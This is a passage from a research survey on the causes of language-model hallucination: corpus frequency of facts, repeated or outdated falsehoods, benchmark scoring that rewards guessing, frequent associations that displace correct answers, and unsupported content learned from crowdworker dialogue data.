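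Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned T5 and GPT-2, models from around 2019, on invented biographies, and again found fewer false statements when fewer facts appeared only once. Repeating a random 5% of the examples ten times, late in training, cut the smallest T5 model's hallucination rate by about 40%. In GPT-2, late repetition raised the rate, while early repetition cut it by 8 to 10%. They argue that this challenges the practice of removing all duplicates from training data. But the repetition seems to have worked by steering the model toward facts it had already learned well, and accuracy on direct questions hardly changed. I expect a smaller benefit in dialogue, where the user picks the subject.

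### Rare facts in real corpora

Kandpal and colleagues reported in 2023 that models answer questions about an entity more accurately when it appears more often in the pretraining corpus. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) extended this finding using Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023. The model's accuracy also rose with the frequency of the specific name used in the question, but the entity's total frequency under all its names predicted accuracy better.

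In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed the effect through training. They took saved copies, or checkpoints, of the Allen Institute's OLMo-7B from the start of pretraining to step 400,000 (about 1.7 trillion tokens) and asked each one about the same 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They measured a fact's frequency by counting the documents in the corpus that contain both its subject and its object, such as "France" and "Paris".

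The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a correct answer was weak at step 10,000, but it had reached 0.95 by step 30,000 and was 0.93 at the last checkpoint (1 would be a perfect straight line). Accuracy in English was about 80% by step 50,000 and barely improved after that.

The 0.93 is presumably a correlation over groups of facts with similar counts, because individual facts are much harder to predict. Liu and colleagues looked for the count that best separates the facts OLMo recalls from those it doesn't. For English, this cutoff was 108 documents, and it classified 82% of the facts correctly. Predicting that the model would recall every fact would have been right about 80% of the time. Nearly all of the roughly 215 misclassified facts were above the cutoff but the model still got them wrong, and competition from more frequent associations may account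 for some of these errors. In Arabic, the model recalled 209 facts that fell below the Arabic cutoff. Liu and colleagues attribute such cases mainly to transfer from English, where the same facts are common.

This was one model, and nobody altered its corpus to measure the effect. Experiments that plant facts in the corpus can measure it. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (November 2026) mixed biographies of invented people into ordinary web text and varied how often each person appeared. It reports that pretraining with four-bit numbers, which saves computation, slows the learning of rare facts.

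The effect persists in large models. In a biography-writing test in *Anchored Decoding* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, was substantially less accurate about rare people than about frequently mentioned ones. In the newest models, however, the main problem seems to have shifted from encoding facts to recalling them when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) finds that frontier models have encoded most rare facts but recall them much less reliably than popular facts they have also encoded. Recall is harder when the question presents the fact differently from the training text. Smaller models, such as Gemma3-4B, still have large gaps in what they encode.

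Researchers had usually interpreted the earlier results as a limit on how much a model can store. If recall is now the bottleneck, a bigger model will help less than it would if storage were the limit. The seen-once bound doesn't apply to recall failures, since it concerns facts absent from the training data.

Models answer more accurately when the answer is common in the pretraining corpus, and supplying a text reduces this effect but does not remove it. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat, a small open model, on questions grouped by the number of corpus documents that contain the answer. Closed-book accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in 51 or more documents as for answers found in 1 to 5. When the model received a relevant passage, accuracy still rose with frequency, but much more slowly.

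### Falsehoods that the corpus repeats

More data helps with rare facts, but it doesn't correct false ones if the new text repeats the same mistakes. Suppose 70% of the documents that answer a question give the same wrong answer. A model that matched the corpus perfectly would give that answer 70% of the time, though it would make no errors if the corpus had none. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out" and offer no theorem for it because the mechanism is obvious.

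TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2022, is the classic test of how far models mimic human falsehoods. Developers now often quote accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, but its questions can be hard without involving a misconception. One asks in which years Santa Anna was vice president, which is hard because the answer is obscure, and there is no popular myth about it. A high score on SimpleQA is therefore not much evidence that a model avoids common misconceptions.

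According to Kalai and colleagues, post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. This is plausible, since developers can list the best-known myths and correct them one by one, which they cannot do for millions of birthdays. But models can also learn obscure falsehoods. Until *Nature* exposed the bixonimania hoax in 2026, little had been written about the disease apart from the hoax itself, so a model's training data would have contained few competing claims.

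### Facts that have changed

Many claims in the corpus were true when it was collected but are false today, so fact-checking it then would not have removed them. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, notes that models absorb outdated information along with everything else, up to a fixed knowledge cutoff (the date when the training text ends).

A model cannot learn about changes that happen after its training cutoff. Changes shortly before the cutoff are also a problem, because most of the corpus is older. If an official held a post for ten years and left six months before the cutoff, far more documents will name that official than the successor. Frequent mention helps the model recall most facts, but here it favors the wrong answer.

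There is less evidence on the size of this problem than on rarity. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, list outdated text separately from noise, and put noise at error rates of 2 to 3% and staleness at over 50% after six months. The staleness figure can't hold for facts in general, since birthdays never change and capitals rarely do, but it might be realistic for things like prices.

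A model tends to give a high probability to an outdated answer or a falsehood that appeared many times in its pretraining corpus, so telling it to decline when unsure would do little. Supplying a current text is a better remedy, as long as the model follows that text rather than what it learned in pretraining.

### Declining to answer

The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked about rare topics often produce fluent falsehoods and express no uncertainty. A model could avoid such errors by declining to answer. "I don't know" is a valid reply under the seen-once theorem, so a model that gave it for every birthday it had not learned would make no errors.

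Mohsin and colleagues call hallucination mathematically inevitable. They list all possible models and define a "true" answer function that differs from each model's output on at least one input. Such a function always exists, but it has no particular connection to real questions. They also count refusing to answer as a failure, which they call incompleteness. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a calculator and a fixed database of answers would never hallucinate if it output "I don't know" for everything else. The two groups mostly disagree about whether a refusal counts as an error. Pretraining alone doesn't produce anything like the database program because that program would be a badly calibrated model of the corpus.

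Later training could, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models for the fact that it often doesn't. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If the model's chance of being right is $q$, a guess earns $q$ points on average and declining earns nothing, so even a 1-in-365 stab at a birthday pays. With a penalty of $L$ points for a wrong answer, guessing pays only if

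$$q-(1-q)L>0,\quad\text{that is,}\quad q>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, guessing is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. A penalty of 9 points raises that threshold to 90%. Of the ten influential benchmarks examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA to illustrate the effect. The last column here applies a penalty of 1.

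| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct minus wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, at 21.8% against 20.2%. Its accuracy had been lower because it declined to answer more often, not because it had less knowledge stored.

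Their proposed fix, which they call an open rubric, is to state the scoring rule in the question. In February 2026 they tried it with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also added a safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four models (GPT-5 went from 49% to 42%), so a developer optimizing for accuracy would drop it. With the rule stated and a penalty of 1, it raised all four scores, and GPT-5's went from 0.18 to 0.30. It also helped when the stated penalty was zero, but that comparison is less convincing because the model then picked the better of its two answers and never declined. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

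This experiment changed the prompts and filtered the answers, but it didn't train a model. It supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage caution, but it doesn't show that training a model on open rubrics would teach it to decline at the right times. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely state a penalty, so a model might learn to be careful only when the prompt mentions one.

Finished models differ widely in how often they decline, which suggests that training has a large influence. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models the names of 200 invented microbes and explicitly allowed "NA" as an answer. The models made up an answer in 33.6% of cases. The rate was 0.5% for the smallest GPT-5 model, GPT-5-nano, 2.5% for the full-sized GPT-5, and 92% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A model evidently doesn't have to be very large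 to decline most of the time. But every name was fake, so a model that always declined would have scored perfectly, and the result doesn't show whether GPT-5-nano also declines questions it could have answered.

Newer models are not reliably more cautious. Live in the Future reported figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis for GPT-5.5 on a knowledge benchmark in spring 2026. When the model did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 86% of the time. The equivalent shares in the SimpleQA table are 25% for GPT-5-mini and 97% for o4-mini, though the questions were different.

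Models will still need to decline to answer some questions however much they know, because some questions have no answer a model could find, as Kalai and colleagues point out. Access to a search engine doesn't change the incentive to guess. If the retrieved text doesn't settle the question, a benchmark that scores answers only as right or wrong still rewards guessing.

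## Frequent associations that displace the right answer

A model can give a false answer even though it has learned the right one. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* includes a question about a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture, was a foreign member of the Royal Society and never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Edward Witten and Albert Einstein. The last detail rules out Einstein, but a model may still choose him because it associates the other details so strongly with his name. The same model might answer correctly if asked directly whether Einstein won the prize. The seen-once bound does not cover such errors or other failures of recall.

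Most of the evidence comes from closed-book or forced-choice tests, in which a model completes a sentence or picks one of two answers. None of it comes from dialogues, so it applies only indirectly to grounded conversation.

### Knowledge overshadowing

*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported that models trained only on true statements still combine them into false ones. When a question contains several conditions, a common condition can overshadow a rarer one. A follow-up paper, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a model that names Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. The model associates "North Korea" with him so strongly that "singer" has almost no effect on its answer.

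To measure this, they trained models from scratch on artificial statements. The statements come in two groups that share most of their words, $X$, and differ in one distinguishing part, $a$ or $b$, which determines the correct continuation, $Y_a$ or $Y_b$. An everyday equivalent is "Happy New", which leads to "Year", and "Happy Groundhog", which leads to "Day". If group $a$ is the more common one, the relative hallucination rate is

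$$R=\frac{P(Y_a\mid X,b)}{P(Y_a\mid X,a)}$$

A model that always tells the groups apart has $R=0$, and one that ignores the distinguishing part has $R=1$. Zhang and colleagues varied the ratio $\rho$ of common to rare statements from 2:1 to 100:1 and found

$$R(\rho)=\alpha\log\frac{\rho}{\rho_c}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\rho_c$ are fitted constants. Going from 2:1 to 20:1 therefore adds as much to $R$ as going from 5:1 to 50:1. The line has to flatten at some point, since a model can't do worse than ignore $b$ completely. They also compared the open model OLMo with its public corpus, and again the more frequent knowledge tended to displace the less frequent.

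$R$ rose in the same way when the shared text was longer relative to the distinguishing part. In the prompt about North Korea, the distinguishing part is "singer", one token out of seven.

More surprisingly, $R$ rose with model size. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training data more and so lose rare distinctions. But Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, found larger models less prone to shortcuts. They asked models to compare quantities, such as the lengths of the Danube and the Nile. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a few surface cues predicted the choice better than the model's own numerical estimates did. Models with 32 billion parameters used their numerical knowledge selectively, when it was more reliable. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues' artificial statements consist of randomly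 chosen tokens, so a larger model has no background knowledge to help it distinguish the two groups.

*Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) traced overshadowing to competing pathways through the attention heads, the model components that carry information between words.

### The odds of a wrong association

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* puts this competition into a formula. A prompt $z$ activates several associations, each made up of a key $k$ and a task $t$. The key is a cue such as "special relativity", and the task is the relation that the model retrieves in response, such as who formulated it. An association's prior weight is its frequency in the corpus, $\pi(k,t)=\pi(k)\,\pi(t\mid k)$. The model's answer is an average over all the associations:

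$$P(y\mid z)=\sum_{k,t}P(k,t\mid z)\,P(y\mid z;k,t)$$

Suppose that only two associations matter, $a_r$, which leads to the right answer $y_r$, and $a_w$, which leads to the wrong answer $y_w$. Let $g_r(z)$ and $g_w(z)$ be the factors by which the prompt raises or lowers their weights. Then

$$\frac{P(a_w\mid z)}{P(a_r\mid z)}=\frac{\pi(a_w)}{\pi(a_r)}\cdot\frac{g_w(z)}{g_r(z)}$$

If the wrong association is 10 times as frequent as the right one, the evidence in the prompt must favor the right one by more than 10 to 1 to overturn it. With evidence of 5 to 1, the wrong association is still twice as likely, and it takes evidence of 20 to 1 to make the right one twice as likely.

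The main theorem, however, leaves the evidence out. It assumes that once the prompt has narrowed the field to two associations, nothing else in it shifts weight between them, so $g_w=g_r$. This gives

$$\frac{P(y_w\mid z)}{P(y_r\mid z)}\gtrsim\frac{\pi(a_w)}{\pi(a_r)}\cdot\frac{P(y_w\mid z;a_w)}{P(y_r\mid z;a_r)}\gtrsim 1$$

The last step holds because the wrong association is by definition more frequent than the right one, and the theorem assumes that it produces its answer at least as reliably. In the example, the odds stay at 10 to 1 in favor of the wrong answer however clear the prompt is, so the model is wrong about ten times in eleven.

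The theorem follows mostly from its assumption, because if the evidence has no effect, only frequency can decide the answer. If the keys are simply the two names, a model's odds of choosing Einstein over Witten would be the same whether the description included or excluded a Nobel Prize.

The researchers defend the assumption for keys that rarely occur together in the corpus. In their example, many models asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away choose walking, although the car has to be there. Texts about short distances usually mention walking and seldom mention car washes, so a model has had little chance to learn which cue matters when both appear. The researchers accept that if two keys often occur together in the corpus, the prompt can shift the weights and prevent the error. Checking whether errors become rarer as two keys co-occur more often could test this, but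 it requires access to the corpus, which the researchers did not have.

An appendix gives a weaker, more plausible version. The prompt can multiply or divide the weight of each association by up to $B$, so it can change the odds by at most $B^2$. If the prior is 10 to 1, the prompt can't overturn it when $B=3$, because the evidence can reach only 9 to 1, but it can when $B=4$, because the evidence can reach 16 to 1. The paper doesn't estimate $B$ for a real model, so we can't use this version to predict which questions a model will get wrong.

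The proof of the main theorem also has a gap in how it handles tasks. After narrowing each key to two possible tasks, it should rescale their shares to add up to 1, but it drops the rescaling factor on the grounds that it is bounded. The factor can be arbitrarily large or small. Suppose that $k_w$ occurs with its task 90% of the time, $k_r$ occurs with its own task 1% of the time, and neither occurs with the other's task. In the formula, these shares give the wrong association a 90-fold advantage. After rescaling, each task has probability 1 given its key, so the advantage disappears. Task frequencies may therefore not affect the result, although key frequencies still do.

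A later paper by an overlapping team, *When the Wrong Key Wins*, avoids this gap by using keys alone. It also lets the wording of the question, $x_q$, count as evidence:

$$\frac{P(y_w\mid z,x_q)}{P(y_r\mid z,x_q)}\propto\frac{\pi(k_w)}{\pi(k_r)}\cdot\frac{P_{\mathrm{pre}}(x_q\mid k_w)}{P_{\mathrm{pre}}(x_q\mid k_r)}$$

Here $P_{\mathrm{pre}}$ stands for frequencies in the pretraining corpus. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the question's wording occurred with each key, not on what the question logically implies. This could explain why exclusions have so little effect. "Never received the Nobel Prize" contains the words "Nobel Prize", which presumably occur near Einstein's name far more often than near Witten's. The formula holds only if the model's weights follow corpus frequencies.

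### TrapQA

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* tests the theory with TrapQA, a benchmark in two parts. For the first part, the researchers collected 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages and selected the most similar pairs. Google's Gemini then wrote a description that fits both scientists in a pair, followed by one fact that rules out one of them. After filtering, 2,925 questions remained. The models received the description and the two names, and could not search the web.

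The researchers also asked about the deciding fact separately for each scientist, with questions such as "Did Albert Einstein receive the Nobel Prize in Physics?" The table gives results for four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Reasoning | Error rate | Error rate when both separate answers were right | Share of errors with both separate answers right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
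| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.90% | 18.99% | 60.66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 6.22% | 2.62% | 36.26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | off | 37.23% | 34.46% | 55.10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | on | 10.56% | 6.04% | 45.31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 2.50% | 2.01% | 78.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 3.15% | 2.59% | 80.43% |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.76% | 7.91% | 57.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 10.26% | 6.25% | 53.00% |

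Error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Gemini's rates may be low partly because it generated the questions. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot, GPT-5.2 a little and Gemini not at all. Lehmann and colleagues similarly found that asking models to reason step by step made them rely more on the numbers they had learned.

In six of the eight set-ups, the model had answered both separate questions correctly for more than half of its errors. This probably overstates how often it knew the facts, because it can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question. Claude at low effort made 699 errors, and had both separate answers right for 424 of them. It got only one of the two right on another 667 questions. If it knew one fact in each of those cases and guessed the other at random, it should have got both right by luck about equally often. At the error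 rate of those 667 questions, lucky guesses would account for about 266 of the 424 errors. But if Claude answers "no" whenever it is unsure, none of the 424 involved lucky guesses, because each pair of questions has one "yes" and one "no" as its correct answers. So between 23% and 61% of its errors involved facts it knew.

The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of questions, but fame did not explain the errors, since every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. Claude at low effort was wrong on 17.4% of them and on 34.2% of the others. This fits poorly with a simple reading of the formula, in which the more frequent name has the higher prior. The researchers conclude that specific pairings, such as a person with an award or a university, cause the errors. Fame may also help a model rule someone out, since models are more likely to be right about which prizes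 a famous scientist has won. When the models got only one of the separate answers right, they made more errors if they had missed the fact that ruled out the wrong scientist.

When the researchers supplied profiles of both scientists, the error rate fell to zero in six of the eight set-ups and was at most 3.38% in the other two. This is encouraging for grounded dialogue, although the profiles did not contradict what the models had memorized.

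The second part of TrapQA has 500 everyday questions with two options each. In one, a mechanic wants to read a mower's serial plate and try a new key in its fuel cap, and the model must choose between driving the mower to the workshop and walking there without it. Gemini got 3.6% of these questions wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. These questions are closer to a grounded conversation than the ones about scientists, because the prompt contains the deciding information. But the researchers chose the tempting cues from a database of human word associations, and they did not measure how often anything occurred in a pretraining corpus in either part. TrapQA therefore shows that models fail to use facts they have, but not that corpus frequency is the reason.

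### Removing a keyword

*When the Wrong Key Wins* looks for the words in a question that push a model toward the wrong answer. The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, and 1,084 of the scientist questions for which it knew both facts. They measured its preference for the wrong name as

$$m(x)=\ell(y_w\mid x)-\ell(y_r\mid x)$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of a name, given the prompt $x$. They then neutralized one keyword at a time, such as the name of an award, by replacing its internal representation with an average one. This shifted the average preference by 0.45 on questions the model had got wrong and by 0.50 on those it had got right. Neutralizing other words of the same length shifted it by less than 0.04.

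The model also associated the keywords more strongly with one person than with the other. The researchers asked it to describe each scientist. For questions it had got wrong, the keyword appeared in 41.4% of descriptions of the person whose profile it came from and 7.8% of descriptions of the other. The figures were similar for questions it had got right (38.5% and 6.5%), so a strong association is not by itself a sign of error. Pairs in which the two keywords were associated with different scientists were more common in the errors (19.3% of keyword pairs) than in the correct answers (13.7%).

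For 91 of the errors, the researchers picked a pair of keywords that had strong, opposite effects and had the model answer each question ten more times.

| Keyword neutralized | Right answers | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37.9% | 60.9% |
| The one favoring the wrong answer | 52.4% | 44.7% |
| The one favoring the right answer | 15.4% | 83.5% |
| Both | 25.9% | 70.5% |

Removing the misleading keyword raised the share of right answers from 38.0% to about 54%, while neutralizing random words of the same length left it unchanged. The researchers selected the 91 questions for strong opposing effects, which makes them a favorable sample. The test shows that particular words in a prompt can cause an error, but not how the model came to associate those words with the wrong person.

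### Controlling how often a model sees a pairing

To test whether frequency creates these associations, the same researchers invented 50 pairs of people and controlled how often training sentences linked each person to an institution. Suppose one pair is Ann and Bea, and the invented institutions are North and South. Each woman is the subject of 40 sentences. At the highest dose, 28 of Ann's sentences link her to South and 2 link her to North, and these counts are reversed for Bea. At dose zero, each woman has 2 sentences for each institution. Neutral facts fill the remaining sentences.

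After training, the model received biographies of both women and a question whose correct answer was Ann. Both biographies mentioned North in one version and South in the other, so the institution could not help the model choose between the women. If the training frequencies had no effect, the model's preference for Bea should be the same in both versions. The researchers measured how much stronger that preference was when the biographies mentioned North.

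| Model | Dose 0 | Dose 0.25 | Dose 0.5 | Dose 0.75 | Dose 1 | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | .028 | .055 | .131 | .200 | .232 | .221 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | .002 | .013 | .014 | .024 | .064 | .054 |
| Ministral-3-3B | .013 | .059 | .095 | .285 | .564 | .531 |

The preference rose with the dose in all three models, and the slope was positive in all nine training runs (three random seeds per model).

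This experiment gives stronger evidence of causation than a correlation in a natural corpus, where frequent facts also tend to be older, simpler or more widely agreed upon. It used invented people, kept the test questions the same, started every run from the same saved model, and changed only the frequency of the pairings.

Frequency moved the preference in the predicted direction, but by much less than the formula implies if taken literally. At the highest dose, North occurs 14 times as often with Bea as with Ann, and South occurs 14 times as often with Ann as with Bea. Swapping the institution should therefore change the odds by a factor of 14 × 14, or 196. The values in the table are log-probabilities per token, so for a four-token name they correspond to a factor of about 10 in Ministral, 2.5 in Qwen and 1.3 in Llama. The biographies in the prompt may have limited the effect of frequency,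 or the training may have been too short.

The researchers also started from finished chat models, with about 3 billion parameters, rather than repeating pretraining. They trained only the last four blocks of layers and the final normalization layer, on 4,000 sentences. Associations that form across a whole network over trillions of tokens could be stronger or weaker. The experiment measured a shift in preference between two supplied names, which may be too small to change the answer.

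Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, intervened in pretraining by training models with 163 million parameters from scratch. They asked the models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. The corpus mentions France about three times as often as Brazil. Early in training, the models tended to pick the country mentioned more often. Later they tended to pick the one in a particular position in the question, and finally the correct one. The last phase appeared only if the corpus contained enough worked examples of the task.

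When Chan and colleagues rebalanced the corpus to mention all countries about equally often, the early preference for frequent names became much weaker and the models learned the task sooner. Larger models in the OLMo-2 family went through the same phases in the same order, though the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models never learned to compare countries by area. In the 32-billion-parameter model, frequency was the best predictor of the answer in 15 of 18 variants of the task at the first checkpoint, and later phases mostly replaced it.

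This fits the finding that fame doesn't explain errors on TrapQA, since the preference for frequent names had largely faded by the end of training. The small models still showed some of this preference, as they were more accurate when the correct answer was the more frequent name. Rebalancing the corpus also meant selecting different documents, so changes of topic may account for part of the effect. Chan and colleagues did not alter the larger models' training data, so they could only observe the phases in those models.

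### Errors about popular subjects

Errors from rare facts mostly affect obscure subjects, whereas a strong association requires a subject that the corpus mentions often. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The two names occur together very often, and "Chicago" correctly answers some other questions about Obama.

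They had two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, complete 12,293 sentences of this kind. To identify errors that came from an association, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They counted a wrong answer as an associated error if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did. They counted the rest as unassociated, meaning the model was probably guessing from the form of the sentence. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and a different one would change the exact shares.

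Cheang and colleagues measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views. The figures are for Llama.

| Popularity of the subject | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors made up about 1% of all errors on the least popular subjects and 29% on the most popular. People presumably ask about popular subjects more often, so associated errors could make up a larger share in ordinary use than in this test.

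These errors are also harder to catch. Cheang and colleagues trained detectors on the models' internal states and scored them on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect separation of right from wrong answers). The best detector for Llama scored 0.93 on unassociated errors but only 0.69 on associated ones. The probability the model assigned to its answer scored 0.49 on associated errors, no better than chance. The researchers explain that an associated error uses the same recall process as a correct answer, so the internal states look much alike.

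This limits what we can expect from training a model to decline. After training on 1,000 examples of unassociated errors, Llama declined to answer 82% of new questions of that type. With the same number of associated errors, it declined only 33%. On TrapQA, DeepSeek without reasoning reported the same average confidence in its right and wrong answers, about 85 out of 100.

### Correcting the imbalance

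Developers can try to counter a dominant association while the model is generating its answer. Zhang and colleagues designed a method for this called CoDA. It masks parts of the prompt and compares the model's predictions with and without them to find words the model is neglecting, then adjusts the probabilities to give those words more influence. CoDA needs no further training, and it improved results by 27.9% on the researchers' own overshadowing test.

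In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) try to change the model itself. They imagine a corpus that contains "Brand A shoes are red" 1,000 times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue". A model can reach a low training loss by linking "shoes are" with "red" and ignoring the brand. They argue that more exposure to the rare fact might not be enough unless training first lowers the probability of the dominant falsehood, an approach they call "debiasing then learning".

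The first step is to find the falsehoods. For each type of question, the researchers collect the 20 answers that the model gives most often, and use five of them as false answers to each training question. They then train the model on pairs of a true answer $o_+$ and a false answer $o_-$ to the question $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(o_+\mid x)}{P_0(o_+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(o_-\mid x)}{P_0(o_-\mid x)}\right)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CT}}$$

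$P_\theta$ is the model being trained, $P_0$ is a frozen copy made before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are constants. The first term falls when the true answer gains probability relative to the false one. This can happen when the false answer loses probability while the true one stays improbable, so the researchers add $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CT}}$, the ordinary next-word loss on the true answer.

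On PopQA, a set of short questions mostly about little-known subjects, the method raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 13.05% to 37.69%. The next-word loss alone raised it to 29.97%, so about two-thirds of the gain came from further exposure to the facts and one-third from lowering the falsehoods. With the first term alone, accuracy fell to 9.67%. The first term contributed more for Llama3-8B, where the next-word loss alone reduced accuracy from 23.66% to 13.40%, while the full method raised it to 50.16%.

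The evidence that these models already had the right answers is weak. Asked "What is Yungay the capital of?", the untrained model ranked "Yungay Province" 29th among its 50 candidate answers, with a probability of about $6\times10^{-33}$. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence of a latent memory of the fact, but a model could guess that answer from the name in the question.

Despite its name, PretrainRL is applied after pretraining. Liu and colleagues trained models with three passes through about 13,000 of PopQA's roughly 14,000 questions, so the reported accuracy seems to measure mainly how well a model memorized the answers it was taught. They report no noticeable decline in other abilities, but Qwen3-4B's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 71.80 to 66.07.

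## What fine-tuning on human conversations adds

Fine-tuning is the main alternative to pretraining bias as an explanation for unsupported replies. Crowdworkers wrote the conversations used to fine-tune dialogue models and often added opinions, memories and facts of their own. A model that learns to predict such replies may invent personal details and extra facts even if its pretraining corpus has no relevant bias.

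### What the crowdworkers wrote

Dziri, Milton and colleagues audited Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. Two students with a background in linguistics labeled 200 randomly chosen training replies from each. They found content that the supplied text did not support in 62.0% of the replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, 66.5% from CMU-DoG and 63.9% from TopicalChat. The researchers had dropped the Wizard of Wikipedia replies for which the wizard selected no sentence, so every reply labeled from that dataset was written by someone who had picked a text to use.

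Four crowdworkers then labeled 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and found unsupported content in 74.4% of them. The students had found it in 62.0% of their sample of 200. The difference is too large to be sampling error, so the crowdworkers were probably stricter than the students.

The annotators also labelled the speech acts in each reply, using a scheme that William Stiles published in 1992. "Disclosure" reveals the speaker's opinions, feelings or experiences, and "edification" gives objective information. The other four types are advice, questions, acknowledgements, and confirmation, which compares the speaker's experience with the other person's. In one example, the supplied text describes how time-travel stories work, and the worker replies that the best time travel is in a Harry Potter story and that it "breaks zero logical rules". The reply is both disclosure and edification,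 and none of it comes from the text.

Disclosure, such as sharing feelings, accounted for 50.9% of the unsupported content in Wizard of Wikipedia, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in TopicalChat. Edification, or adding extra facts, was also common. The pretraining skews that lead a model to confuse two physicists do little to explain a claim to love surfing. Imitation of the crowdworkers is the more natural explanation for at least half of the unsupported material in these datasets.

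### Amplification in the fine-tuned models

Dziri, Milton and colleagues next fine-tuned three models on each dataset, and the same two students labeled 200 test replies per model. GPT-2 had no special way of handling the supplied text. DoHA, built on the pretrained model BART, processes the text and the conversation separately. CTRL is a version of GPT-2 with extra inputs meant to keep it faithful to the text. The table gives the results for Wizard of Wikipedia.

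| Source of replies | Wholly unsupported | Partly unsupported | Total unsupported | Supported but uncooperative | Supported and cooperative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crowdworkers | 19.7% | 42.3% | 62.0% | 8.5% | 24.1% |
| GPT-2 | 66.0% | 15.2% | 81.2% | 3.6% | 11.7% |
| DoHA | 39.6% | 28.9% | 68.5% | 7.1% | 12.7% |
| CTRL | 31.0% | 5.0% | 36.0% | 42.0% | 19.5% |

GPT-2's total was 19.2 points higher than the crowdworkers', an effect the researchers call amplification. Wholly unsupported replies rose by 46.3 points and partly unsupported ones fell, although the paper describes the 19.2 points as a rise in "full" hallucination. The total increase was about 15 points on each of the other two datasets. Crowdworkers typically combined a fact from the text with a personal remark, and GPT-2 often left out the fact. When asked what it thought of cinematography, it wrote "I've been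 doing the art of photography for over 15 years now".

The evidence for amplification is weaker for other models. DoHA's 6.5-point increase on Wizard of Wikipedia is within the sampling error for two sets of 200 replies. The comparison also used human replies from the training data and model replies from the test data, so the two sets did not respond to the same turns.

An earlier study suggests instead that even GPT-2 is more faithful to the supplied text than the crowdworkers were. *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues, 2021) scored Wizard of Wikipedia replies with a classifier that predicts whether one text entails another. By this measure, the supplied text entailed 23% of the crowdworkers' training replies, 34.2% of GPT-2's replies and 45.1% of T5's. The models also took a larger share of their words from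 the text (56% for GPT-2 and 64% for T5, against 43% for the crowdworkers), while using the first person slightly more often. Copied words may make a reply look better supported to a classifier than to a linguist. But human raters also found fewer hallucinations in T5's replies. In *FAITHDIAL*, they judged 48.0% of the replies from a T5 model fine-tuned and tested on Wizard of Wikipedia to be hallucinated, well below either figure for the crowdworkers.

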